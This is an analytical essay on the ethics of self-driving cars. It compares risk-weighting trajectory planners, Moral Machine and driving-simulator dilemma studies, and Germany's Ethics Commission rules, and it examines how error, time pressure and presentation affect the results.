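Here *p* is the probability of a collision and *H* is the expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated *H* from American crash records, using the chance of a serious injury. *H* depends on the masses and speeds of those involved, the angle and area of impact, and whether a vehicle protects the road user. They deliberately left out age and gender.

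The planner then gives each path a risk cost, which it calculates from four terms:

- *J*<sub>B</sub> is the average risk of all road users.
- *J*<sub>E</sub> is the average difference in risk between any two of them.
- *J*<sub>M</sub> is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It comes from Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst-off.
- *J*<sub>R</sub> is a discount on the risks of people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

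The total is

*J* = *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>B</sub> + *w*<sub>E</sub>*J*<sub>E</sub> + *w*<sub>M</sub>*J*<sub>M</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>*J*<sub>R</sub>

where each *w* is a weight that someone has to choose. In normal driving, the planner adds costs for lost time and discomfort and takes the cheapest path. It also has a maximum acceptable risk, and it may exceed this only if it has no other option.

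A self-driving car travelling at 50 km/h might come up behind a cyclist travelling at 20 km/h while another car approaches in the opposite lane. If the self-driving car weighs 1,500 kg and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, hitting the cyclist from behind would speed the cyclist up by 30 × 1,500/1,590, or about 28 km/h, and slow the car by less than 2 km/h. The cyclist would therefore bear nearly all the risk. A head-on crash with the other car would endanger the people in both cars.

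The remaining numbers in this example are invented. If the car passes narrowly, within its lane, it has a 30-in-a-million chance of hitting the cyclist and a 2-in-a-million chance of hitting the oncoming car. If it passes wide, the chances are 5 and 12 in a million. Each car has one occupant, and the harm from a crash is 0.2 for the cyclist and 0.3 for each occupant. The cyclist's risk from a narrow pass is therefore 30 × 0.2 = 6 in a million. The table gives all the risks in millionths.

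| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Average risk | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pass | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.40 | 3.60 |
| Wide pass | 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.73 | 1.73 |

The narrow pass has the lower average risk, while the wide pass divides the risk more equally. If average risk and equality have the same weight, the wide pass has a penalty of 4.47 and the narrow pass 6.00, so the car takes the wide pass. It takes the narrow pass only if the weight on equality is less than about 18% of the weight on average risk.

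Responsibility can tip the balance too. The planner holds motor vehicles slightly responsible for risk however well they behave, because they bring most of the danger to the road. If it discounts the risks of both car occupants by 20%, the average falls to 2.32 for the narrow pass and 2.25 for the wide one, and the wide pass now wins on average risk as well. (This calculation averages the discounts. The published formula adds them up while averaging the risks, so with three road users, a discount of more than a third would reward the car for endangering the responsible person.)

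The worst possible harm, *J*<sub>M</sub>, is 0.3 for both passes, because either could end in a head-on crash and *J*<sub>M</sub> ignores how likely that is. It can't separate the two passes, but it matters if the car can also wait behind the cyclist, which rules out that crash. The other terms are only a few millionths, so *J*<sub>M</sub> would overwhelm them at equal weights. The planner can shrink *J*<sub>M</sub> by raising it to a power, but somebody has to choose the power.

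Waiting would be safer than either pass but would take longer, so whether the car overtakes depends partly on the weight given to lost time. The maximum acceptable risk limits how much safety the car can trade for time. If nobody's risk may exceed 5 in a million, the car may make the wide pass but not the narrow one. If the limit is 3 in a million, it has to wait.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They weighted the principles equally and compared the planner with a selfish one, which minimized only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users. Their planner left the car with a risk similar to the selfish planner's, but substantially reduced the risk to others, especially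 pedestrians and cyclists.

In the simulated accidents, however, pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, which the researchers attribute to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The researchers left out the responsibility term because the other road users in the simulation did not react to the car. The results suggest that a planner can shift risk away from vulnerable people with little added risk to its passengers, but they do not show how many injuries it would prevent on real roads.

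*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) proposes a planner that can minimize risk from any road user's perspective. Engineers could use it to see how a car would drive if it put a cyclist's safety first.

### Small risks in a large fleet

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who worked on the Moral Machine, replied to the critics in a 2019 paper about trolleys and bull bars. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, the three concede that trolley problems simplify reality and that real-life problems are statistical. A bull bar, for example, is a metal frame that protects the front of a car but makes it more dangerous to pedestrians. A driver who fits one doesn't choose whom it will hurt, but if enough drivers fit them, more pedestrians will be badly hurt.

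The same is true of overtaking. Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars makes 100 million passes a year like the one in the example. Narrow passes would seriously injure about 600 cyclists and 120 people in cars. Wide passes would seriously injure about 100 cyclists and 720 people in cars. Whoever sets the passing distance therefore decides whether 500 more cyclists or 600 more people in cars are seriously injured each year, although no single car faces a dilemma.

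This is a good answer to engineers who think careful design removes the moral question. It also allows better options than a crash dilemma does, because engineers have months to think of them. The cars could wait for a gap in the traffic, or pass more slowly so that a collision would do less harm.

But the reply does not show that answers to crash dilemmas are the right data for setting the passing distance. The Moral Machine never varied the risk, so it cannot show how many extra injuries to car occupants people would accept to prevent one injury to a cyclist.

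### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues do not specify final weights or a maximum acceptable risk. They think these should come from a "social consensus" among road users, which might differ between countries, and they plan to ask people for their preferences. The choice between written rules and people's intuitions therefore remains, but it now applies to overtaking instead of crashes.

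A legislature could write a rule, such as a minimum passing distance, or a general principle that determines the weights. The principle that everyone's risk counts equally favours the narrow pass, which injures 100 fewer people a year, while a principle of protecting vulnerable road users favours the wide one. Switching from wide to narrow passes would fail the German commission's condition that a program to reduce injuries must lower everyone's risk equally, because people who cycle and never travel by car would face more risk and get nothing in return.

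Engineers could instead learn the weights from people. Everyday driving suits this better than crashes do, because drivers overtake cyclists all the time and researchers can record how they do it. They could then use inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much risk those drivers accept for themselves and for others. But drivers who pass too close endanger the cyclist while risking little themselves, so a car trained on their behaviour might learn to favour its occupants over cyclists. Asking people to judge other drivers would partly avoid this problem.

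In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) did ask for such judgements. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed a traffic rule, and whether the trip ended in a minor collision. In one story, a caring or abusive mother is rushing her child to school when the traffic light turns yellow. She either stops or speeds up, and then either arrives on time or has a minor accident.

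In the first experiment, 457 professional ethicists each judged two such stories on a scale from 1 to 10, either as text or as video. Good character raised the average rating by 2.39 points and avoiding a collision by 1.05, while obeying the rule made no significant difference. In the second, 146 students each watched 15 clips in a room with a 360-degree screen. Character again had the largest effect, at 3.27 points when students judged by their own standards, compared with 0.88 for obeying the rule and 0.73 for avoiding a collision.

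The ethicists' preferred moral theories did not significantly affect how much weight they gave any of the three factors. Cecchini and colleagues take this to suggest that ethicists who disagree about theory could agree on how cars should behave in ordinary traffic. That is encouraging, but the experiment may have made agreement easy. Most people will disapprove of an abusive mother whatever their moral theory, and the researchers acknowledge that such vivid characters may have drawn attention away from the driving.

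It is also unclear how to apply the largest effect to a car, which has no character in the ordinary sense. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that people may read aggression or courtesy into how a car brakes and accelerates, but all the drivers in their experiments were human.

The effects that are easier to program depended heavily on whether the ethicists watched videos or read stories. Those who watched videos rated drivers who obeyed the rule 1.66 points higher than drivers who broke it. Those who read stories rated the rule-breakers 1.37 points higher, which the researchers did not expect and cannot fully explain. Avoiding a collision raised ratings by 1.97 points in the stories but had no significant effect in the videos. An engineer relying on the stories might program a car to speed up at a yellow light, while one relying on the videos might program it to stop.

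## Where people's choices and the German code disagree

An engineer has to pick between written rules and people's choices only where the two would lead to different actions. In 2018, Bergmann and colleagues looked for such cases by comparing the choices people made in their driving simulator with the 2017 rules of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving.

The experimenters tested 216 people, 142 at Osnabrück University and the rest at the city hall and a local vehicle inspection office. Fifteen gave up and 12 did badly in training, which left 189. The car drove at a constant 36 km/h through fog that hid everything more than 55 metres ahead. Drivers could not brake, but they could change lanes until they were 15 metres from the people in front of them, which gave them four seconds to choose. Each driver met every case once, in random order, and was told that nobody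 could monitor their choices.

The last column of the table assumes a car that copies whatever most drivers did.

| Case | What drivers did | What the code holds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| One adult in one lane; two, four or six in the other | Hit the single adult in 95.4% of trials | A general program to reduce injuries may be justifiable | Probable agreement |
| Driver's own life or two people | 52% sacrificed themselves | Nobody may require people to sacrifice themselves | Divergence |
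| Driver's own life or three people | 57% sacrificed themselves | Same | Divergence |
| Driver's own life or four people | 63% sacrificed themselves | Same | Divergence |
| Driver's own life or five to seven people | About 70% sacrificed themselves | Same | Divergence |
| Child or adult | 90% spared the child | Age must not count | Divergence |
| Child or elderly person | 91% spared the child | Same | Divergence |
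| Adult or elderly person | 72% spared the adult | Same | Divergence |
| Kneeling adult or standing adult | 62% spared the kneeling adult | Physical constitution must not count; nothing on posture | Unclear |
| Two people on the road or one on the pavement | 85% drove onto the pavement | Those who create traffic risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved | Divergence |
| Three to seven people on the road or one on the pavement | About 92% drove onto the pavement | Same | Divergence |

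### One person or several

Drivers nearly always hit the single adult to spare the people in the other lane, however many there were and whichever lane the car started in. Bergmann and colleagues think reducing the number of victims could be a basic principle for programming cars, because drivers, the main moral theories and the commission all allow for it. But the commission allows less than the drivers did, since it also refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several in an emergency.

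The pavement made surprisingly little difference to what drivers did. All but five of them (2.6%) drove onto it at least once, though the car tilted and made a sound as it mounted the kerb, so they could hardly have missed that they were leaving the road. Bergmann and colleagues infer that the pavement is not a relevant factor for people in these dilemmas, but their design cannot show that. Every pavement trial had one person on the pavement and at least two on the road, so anyone who gave the pavement some weight, but less than a life, would still have swerved. With two people at risk on the road, 85% of drivers hit the single person on the pavement, compared with about 95% when the single person stood in the other lane. The pavement may therefore have mattered to one driver in ten. A trial with one person on the road and one on the pavement would have been a better test.

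The drivers also could not tell whether the people on the road were to blame for being there. The adults were all similar-looking men who stood in the way. Bergmann and colleagues chose them to keep gender and other traits from influencing the choices, but this also removed the information that the commission's rule depends on. A driver who saw both the group and the pedestrian as innocent could compare them only by number. Bergmann and colleagues mention a harder case from the philosophers Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, in which two people carelessly walk in front of the car and it seems unfair that someone on the pavement should suffer for it. People may well choose differently in that case. Users of the Moral Machine, who could see whether pedestrians were crossing legally, tended to favour those who were.

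### Children and the elderly

The clearest conflict is over age. Bergmann and colleagues explain it by distinguishing equal treatment from equal consideration. Equal treatment ignores age. Equal consideration gives everyone's well-being the same weight, which lets a car take into account that a child has more years to lose. They think the drivers followed equal consideration, while the commission followed equal treatment. They also point out that the German constitution does not list age as a forbidden ground of discrimination, so the commission went further than the constitution required.

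But the percentages do not measure how many drivers reject the commission's rule, because a driver who thinks age is irrelevant still has to hit somebody and will spare the child half the time by chance. If 80% of drivers always spared the child and the other 20% ignored age, children would survive in 90% of trials (80% plus half of 20%). By the same arithmetic, 72% of drivers would spare the adult over the elderly person if only 44% favoured the adult and the other 56% were indifferent. The results therefore show that most drivers favoured children, but not that most favoured adults over the elderly.

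The drivers also don't seem to have been counting years of life left. If they had, they should have spared the child more often over an elderly person than over an adult, but the rates were nearly the same, at 91% and 90%. A model with one value-of-life score per person predicts a larger gap. The difference between child and adult is ln(0.90/0.10), or about 2.20, and the difference between adult and elderly person is ln(0.72/0.28), or about 0.94. These add up to 3.14, so the model predicts that 96% of drivers would spare a child over an elderly person. Perhaps drivers treated children as a separate category, or perhaps a fixed minority ignored age in every case, which would keep both rates near 90%.

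An amendment to the code that protected children and otherwise ignored age would satisfy the strongest preference in the data without ranking a 30-year-old above a 60-year-old.

Sparing the kneeling man does not clearly conflict with the code. Bergmann and colleagues expected drivers to spare him because his head was lower and a collision would injure him more seriously. Most did, and the share who spared a child fell from 90% to 79% when the alternative was the kneeling man. But drivers may instead have thought that he could not jump out of the way. A car that avoided the more dangerous collision might comply with the code, because the commission ranked death as worse than injury and kneeling is not a lasting feature of a person's constitution.

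None of the trials asked people to choose between a child on the road and an adult on the pavement, and nobody can work out from the separate results how they would choose.

### How far the results extend

The 189 participants included 127 men and had an average age of 24, so few can have been close in age to the elderly figures they were asked to weigh against others. Participants may also have thought they were supposed to decide by counting lives, as Bergmann and colleagues acknowledge, because 15 of the 21 reported trials set one person's life against a group's.

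Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, also report that people in a driving simulator made largely utilitarian choices. Later researchers at the same institute describe the paper by Bergmann and colleagues as a further elaboration of that study, so it is safer to count the two papers as one piece of evidence.

In *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019) showed 184 people pairs of virtual-reality animations and asked which of two manoeuvres was more acceptable. Some participants saw a human driver and others a self-driving car, from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an uninvolved observer. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated an 84% probability that a participant would prefer endangering a group on the pavement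 to endangering twice as many people on the road.

The trials with children set a child and an adult against three adults, or two children and an adult against five adults. The probability of preferring to endanger the larger, all-adult group was 71%. People were willing to put more lives at risk to spare children. A car that copied them would break the ban on weighing age and give up the reduction in victims that the commission was prepared to allow.

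But participants were unsure of this. Their average confidence was about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 62 in the pavement trials. Observers were among the least confident, at about 36, although an uninvolved bystander is supposed to have the most objective view.

Kallioinen and colleagues also help address a mismatch in the earlier comparison, where the drivers made their own choices but the code is about self-driving cars. Across two experiments, people judged human drivers and self-driving cars in much the same way, though they favored minimizing harm somewhat more for self-driving cars.

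### The Moral Machine and the same rules

Awad and colleagues compared their results with the German code, which they called the only official guidance of its kind at the time. The website's users agreed with the commission that human life comes before animal life. They also strongly favoured saving more people. Awad and colleagues think this is useful to know because the code leaves open whether to do so.

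Users disagreed with the commission about personal features. The four characters they spared most were the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a lone girl than a lone adult. Their weaker preferences for women and for athletic people also conflict with the code. Awad and colleagues warn that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain why.

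Their last comparison is less convincing. They treat the greater tolerance of jaywalkers in some countries as evidence of limits to how well the rule protecting uninvolved people would suit the rest of the world. But crossing illegally is not the same as taking part in creating a risk. The pedestrians on the website are all crossing a road, so none is a bystander on a pavement. The Moral Machine results therefore support the simulator findings about age and numbers, but can't confirm or contradict those about pavements.

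Some German experts objected to the Moral Machine survey itself. In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, Armin Grunwald, a member of the commission, says that neither games nor polls can reveal which norms are ethically permissible. He argues that if they could, the death penalty would be permissible, since a poll after any serious crime would almost certainly favour it. He accuses the Moral Machine's researchers of a beginner's mistake, deriving an "ought" from an "is". Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law, adds that human-rights treaties already prohibit discrimination, so no state bound by them could turn a discriminatory intuition into law.

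Grunwald's charge is too harsh, because Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers need not follow public opinion. But he is right that a large majority does not by itself show that the commission made a mistake. The public may also be closer to the commission than the website's results suggest. Bigman and Gray argue that those results, where they concern personal features, contradict a well-documented preference for equal treatment.

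A car trained to spare children as often as the simulator's drivers did would now break Germany's 2021 act, which the commission's report helped bring about, as Kirchmair (2023) explains in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*.

### Choosing the cliff

The commission and the drivers also seem to disagree about self-sacrifice. On a mountain road, with a rock face on one side and a steep drop on the other, drivers had to hit a group of people or head for a large chasm. Even for two people, 52% chose the chasm. (The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so this could easily be an even split. The 70% for larger groups is a clear majority.)

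These averages combine drivers who chose very differently. About 39% sacrificed themselves every time and 20% never did. Another 17% switched to sacrificing themselves once the group was large enough, most of them at three, four or five people, and the remaining 24% followed no consistent pattern. A car that copied the majority would kill its passenger to save five people, even if that passenger was one of the 20% who would never sacrifice themselves.

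In the commission's cliff example, a driver who chooses the chasm is exercising the freedom that the commission wants to protect. The drivers' behaviour is therefore compatible with the code. The commission objects only when engineers turn that behaviour into a program for other people's cars. The "Mercedes rule" in the 2022 ordinance brings German law a little closer to the drivers' choices, though it does not require a car to sacrifice its occupants.

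Simulated danger is also a poor test of courage. Bergmann and colleagues admit that the results may have been distorted because participants had no survival response, but add that this may also have let them choose morally rather than instinctively.

Kallioinen and colleagues found that answers depended on how deadly the alternative looked and who was answering. With two people in the car and two on the road, the probability of preferring to endanger the occupants was 99% if the car would hit a parked van and 53% if it would go towards a cliff. In the cliff case, the odds of choosing to endanger the occupants were about five times as high for observers as for passengers. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) also report that the perceived risk of injury affected the choice, though most participants programmed their cars to save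 five pedestrians rather than the driver.

Self-interest does not fully explain people's choices. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes earlier work by Frank and colleagues in which participants who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most of them still favoured sacrificing the passenger.

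### Approving of a car and buying one

People are much less generous when choosing which car to buy. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. Average approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, and it rose with the number saved.

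The third survey asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car with someone else, such as a family member. They still tended to consider the sacrifice moral. But when they rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car, the median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers at all costs and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative.

The fourth survey asked each of 267 participants to divide 100 points among different programs, first by how moral the programs were, then by how comfortable the participants would be with other people's cars using them, and finally by how likely the participants were to buy them. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for likelihood of buying.

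People can consistently admire a car that sacrifices its passenger without wanting to be that passenger, just as many admire giving away a kidney without thinking that anyone has to do it. The commission could accept that too, since it denies only that anyone may demand the sacrifice. But participants also welcomed such cars for everyone else, which would protect them as pedestrians without putting them at risk as passengers. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because everyone has a reason to leave the sacrifice to others, and if everyone does so, more people die.

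Governments often solve such problems by making everyone cooperate, as with compulsory vaccination, but participants disliked that idea. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario, even when a self-driving car could save ten people. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

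Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring self-driving cars to sacrifice passengers could cause more deaths than it prevents if it puts people off buying these safer cars. For example, if the cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and programming them to sacrifice passengers would prevent five more a year, a law that delayed the cars by one year would take 200 years to make up for the deaths. These numbers are invented, but dilemmas are rare enough that the delay could easily matter more than the rule. The argument depends on people acting as they say they will, and the researchers warn that attitudes to such a new issue may change.

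Bergmann and colleagues fear that if the choice were left to the market, manufacturers would use passenger protection as a selling point, or even sell better protection to wealthier customers. Bonnefon and colleagues ask whether a buyer who knowingly chose a particular program would share the blame for the deaths it caused.

The commission's position on self-sacrifice conflicts with what most people did in the simulator and with what most said was moral, but fits what they said about laws and about the cars they would buy. Differences between German drivers and American survey participants may explain some of this, though the gap between what people called moral and what they would buy appeared within the same American samples. The task also matters, as Kallioinen and colleagues note in citing an experiment by Luzuriaga and colleagues, where people who programmed a self-driving car endangered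 its occupants more readily than people who drove in a simulator.

The Harvard psychologist Joshua Greene, commenting on the surveys in Wiener Zeitung's *Künstliche Intelligenz auf der Straße*, thinks people must work out how to make their values clear and consistent before they can give them to machines. Until they do, a car trained on moral approval will sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, while one trained on buying preferences will protect the passenger.

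## How much of the disagreement is error

People in a driving simulator can press the wrong key, mistake an adult for a child, or react to how the researchers present the scene. If mistakes like these explained why drivers spare children, an engineer could follow the German code without overruling anything people care about. Random errors have no consistent direction, so the only kind of mistake that can produce a large majority is bias, a consistent shift caused by something the person would not accept as a moral reason, such as the wording of the question.

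### Wrong keys

Sütfeld and colleagues estimated random error from the trials in which one lane was empty. They assumed that nobody wants to hit the only obstacle on the road, so they counted every collision in these trials as an error. Drivers hit the obstacle in 2.8% of these trials when they had four seconds to decide and in 12.0% when they had one. Pressing keys at random would have given 50%. An empty lane appears in only 17 of the 153 possible pairings, or about 100 trials at each time limit, so the two percentages are based on about three and twelve collisions.

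With an error rate, one can correct an observed majority. Let *p* be the share of drivers who mean to spare the child, *e* the chance that a driver does the opposite of what he means to do, and *q* the share who actually spare the child. Some drivers spare the child on purpose, and others mean to hit the child but slip:

*q* = *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

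In the experiment by Bergmann and colleagues, *q* was about 0.90. The error rate, *e* = 0.028, comes from a different experiment with a similar set-up. With these values, *p* is 0.872/0.944, or about 0.92.

The correction moves drivers further from the code. The same formula shows why:

*q* − ½ = (1 − 2*e*)(*p* − ½)

Slips move the result closer to 50%, but they can't move it past 50% unless people slip more than half the time. Drivers who did not care about age would spare the child in about 50% of trials, however often they slipped. Chance doesn't explain the result either, because with 189 drivers and no real preference, it would rarely fall more than seven percentage points from 50%.

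The true error rate for this pairing may be above 2.8%, because telling a child from an adult in fog is harder than telling an occupied lane from an empty one. A higher rate would strengthen the result. At 8%, for example, the corrected figure is about 98%. But the rate can't be much above 10%. If every driver meant to spare the child and 12% made an error, only 88% would have spared the child, which is fewer than actually did.

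Random errors in people's choices can still make a machine trained on them behave worse. A car that made each of the four-second choices as often as drivers did would hit a lone obstacle beside an empty lane about once in 36 encounters. A car that always did what most drivers did would not copy these errors.

### Less time and more time

When Sütfeld and colleagues cut the time drivers had to decide to one second, the range of the fitted value-of-life scores halved. The researchers could not tell whether drivers had weaker preferences under time pressure or just made more mistakes. A rough calculation suggests that mistakes could account for most of the change.

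In a logistic model, the difference between two scores is ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)). Suppose every driver means to make the same choice. With 2.8% slips, *q* is 0.972 and the difference is 3.55. With 12% slips, *q* is 0.88 and the difference is 1.99, which is 44% smaller although nobody has changed their mind. Slips shrink small differences less. If 65.5% of drivers mean to spare a boy rather than a man, the difference falls from 0.60 to 0.48, or by a fifth. Slips should therefore squeeze the ends of the scale most, and this is what happened. With one second to decide, the empty lane and the groups moved closer to their neighbours on the scale. (The calculation is rough because each score depends on many pairings.)

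The drivers also seem to have made mistakes in both directions, as the correction assumes. They changed lanes slightly more often with one second to decide than with four, about 1.04 times per trial against 0.82. They would have changed lanes less often if their only mistake had been failing to react in time.

Other experiments do not satisfy this assumption. Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review 29 papers, including one in which 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. Some had to hit either five pedestrians or one, and 43% spared the five. Others could steer past the five without hitting anyone, and only 62.5% did. If the remaining 37.5% is an error rate that works in both directions, the formula gives

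*p* = (0.43 − 0.375) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.22

That would mean nearly four in five drivers wanted to hit five people instead of one, which is hard to believe. Eye tracking showed that drivers glanced less to the left and right at the critical moment, which suggested that they had frozen. If a mistake can only keep a driver on course towards the five, then 62.5% of drivers who want to swerve succeed, and 0.43/0.625, or about 69%, wanted to spare the five. The share who wanted to spare the five is therefore a small minority or a clear majority, depending on what kind of mistake we assume drivers make. With only 32 drivers split between the two cases, neither figure is reliable.

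*How does the method change what we measure?* also tested time pressure on 93 people wearing headsets, who had either about four seconds or less than two to choose between pairs of humans. The shorter limit reduced the advantage of the young and the disadvantage of the elderly, and may have reduced the preference for women. Participants did not become more reluctant to change lanes, so they were not simply running out of time. They may have pressed wrong keys, misjudged ages, or had too little time to weigh the choice. The experiment could not separate these explanations.

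An earlier study in the same paper, with 85 people, compared a limit of about four seconds with no limit and found no systematic difference. That suggests four seconds is enough to register a preference. It doesn't show that the preference would stay the same after reflection, because people with unlimited time still gave between 72% and 82% of their answers within the other group's limit.

Longer delays can change people's choices in other dilemmas. Sütfeld and colleagues cite work by Suter and Hertwig in which some participants had to answer within eight seconds and others first had to think for three minutes. In difficult cases such as the footbridge, those in a hurry were less willing to sacrifice one person for several. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a 60-person mountain-road experiment in which participants with five seconds to decide sacrificed themselves more often than those with 30.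 Results from simulators that allow four seconds may therefore overstate how many people would, on reflection, die for a stranger. For the choice between a child and an adult, a three-minute condition would be more informative than another comparison of one second with four.

### Text, pictures and headsets

The simulator itself may bias the results. *How does the method change what we measure?* tested this by showing every participant some dilemmas as a road seen from the driver's seat and others as text with simple visual markers. In the first study, about half the participants wore headsets and the rest used an ordinary screen.

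The main preferences were nearly the same in every condition, with participants sparing children about 90% of the time, females about 60% and the elderly about 10%. These figures combine all the pairings in which each kind of person appeared, so they can't be compared directly with the 90% who spared a child over an adult. But they make it unlikely that the preference for children comes from using virtual reality.

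The elderly were an exception. The researchers measured preferences on the same kind of scale as value-of-life scores, where zero means a feature makes no difference. In the second study, being elderly lowered a person's score by 6.9 on average, and a road scene raised elderly people's scores by 4.6 compared with text. The first study found an effect in the same direction, but the result was inconclusive.

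The researchers offer two explanations. The word "elderly" may reduce a person to their age, so that readers give age more weight. Or the elderly figures in the road scenes may have looked too young, and some participants reported needing longer to tell them from other adults. The road scenes seem less likely to have weakened the effect of age in general, because the score of the young did not fall in them.

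Whichever explanation is right, presentation affected how much participants disfavoured old people. A car trained on text answers might protect an old pedestrian less than a car trained on simulator choices would, and neither training set would show which set is closer to people's values. Drivers' 72% preference for an adult over an elderly person is therefore much less reliable than their preference for a child over an adult.

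Participants may also have given the answers they thought society expected, so those in the second study completed a standard questionnaire that measures this tendency. High scorers may have been slightly more inclined to spare women and to stay in their lane, but the data were evidence against any moderate or large effect.

In the footbridge dilemma, by contrast, far more people push the man in virtual reality than endorse the push when they read about it. *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) put 20 participants on a virtual bridge and gave another 20 a written description. Of those who read the description, 20% called the push morally acceptable and 10% said they would do it. The researchers then repeated the experiment with 60 members of the public, again split evenly, and found a similar gap. The table adds three later experiments from the review by Pucci and Gagliardi.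 For the first experiment, the text column gives the share who found the push acceptable.

| Experiment | Participants | Virtual reality | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, mostly students | 40 | 70% | 20% |
| Francis and colleagues, public | 60 | 63% | 10% |
| A robotic device that simulated the push | 40 | 54% | 41% |
| A comparison of pushing with a gesture (push only) | 82 | 53% | 18% |
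| A comparison of people's reasons | 107 | 43% | 31% |

The gap ranges from about 12 to 53 percentage points, always in the same direction. Details of the scene may explain part of it. In the experiments by Francis and colleagues, a voice told participants on the bridge that they could save the people by pushing the man, and that if they were going to do it, they should do it now. The people on the track also shouted for help. The voice added that the choice was the participant's, but it still raised the idea of pushing, and did so urgently. The researchers ruled out the possibility that holding a joystick encourages people to push. When 40 other participants answered written dilemmas, those using a joystick gave much the same answers as those using a keyboard.

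The contrast with traffic makes sense. Philosophers designed the footbridge case to pit the number of lives saved against a strong rule forbidding personal violence, so anything that makes the five victims more vivid or the violence less real can change people's judgments. In traffic, choosing between a child in one lane and an adult in the other involves the same manoeuvre either way. Most people also know roads better than trolleys, and *How does the method change what we measure?* suggests they can therefore rely on existing evaluations or instincts.

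*The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* says that strange scenarios could mislead researchers because minds adapted to everyday life perform badly in them, or because they trigger unusual ways of thinking. But it also reports that people still judged diverting harm differently from pushing someone when the harm was economic, such as the loss of a job. So the strangeness of trolley deaths can't fully explain that difference.

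### When someone really gets hurt

*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* cites a distinction between mundane and experimental realism. A study has mundane realism if it resembles everyday life, and experimental realism if participants find it engaging and take it seriously. A driving simulator has more mundane realism than a trolley problem, but not necessarily more experimental realism.

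*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports an experiment in which 192 students faced two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. After 20 seconds, the five would receive a very painful shock unless the student pressed a button that sent it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students only read a description of the choice, and they were twice as likely not to press the button.

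People appeared less willing to sacrifice one for several in written dilemmas than they were in the laboratory, and the footbridge results differ in the same direction. If this carried over to traffic, real drivers would be even more willing than simulator drivers to save the larger group, and the conflict with the commission over driving onto the pavement would grow. But the laboratory choice was about giving mice a shock, so the result may not apply to choices about human deaths.

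The students with real cages had answered ten trolley-style dilemmas one to two weeks earlier. Those answers did not predict their behaviour, but the sample might have been too small to reveal a weak connection. Bostyn and Roets (2019) reply in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice* that their experiment had a 97% chance of detecting a connection as strong as the one they found among students who only imagined the mice. Answers to trolley dilemmas thus predicted answers to another imagined dilemma better than they predicted a real choice. Among critics, Bialek (2019) rejects the idea that hypothetical cases reveal little about real ones, and Colman, Gold and Pulford point out in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that they had made such comparisons earlier.

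*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports the later experiment with human volunteers, in which hypothetical answers did moderately predict behaviour. The volunteers' gender had no significant effect on whom participants shocked, whereas people in traffic simulations favour women. Participants may care about gender only when lives are at stake, or the real effect may have been too small to detect. The preference for women may also appear mainly when nothing real depends on the choice. If so, it is a bias that engineers should be slow to build into a car. The experiment did not test age, so the preference for children has not been tested in the same way.

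### The answer that the simulator left out

People who think a car should ignore age can't say so in a forced-choice dilemma. Bigman and Gray argue that this design explains why participants in the Moral Machine appear to favor treating lives unequally. To test this, they let participants choose between saving one group, saving the other, and having the car treat both equally. Large majorities chose equal treatment for age, gender and social status.

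Drivers in the simulator had to choose whether to spare the child or the adult. They were never asked whether the car should let age decide, so they could not give the German code's answer, which is that it should not. This omission matters a great deal when judging how far the drivers disagree with the code.

One person with consistent preferences can produce both results. Suppose a woman most wants the car to ignore age but, if it must choose by age, would rather it spared the child. In a forced choice she spares the child every time, and in the survey by Bigman and Gray she chooses equal treatment. Neither answer is an error, because the two questions had different options. If both results hold for the same population, many people must be like her, since at most about 20% of the simulator's drivers can have chosen at random.

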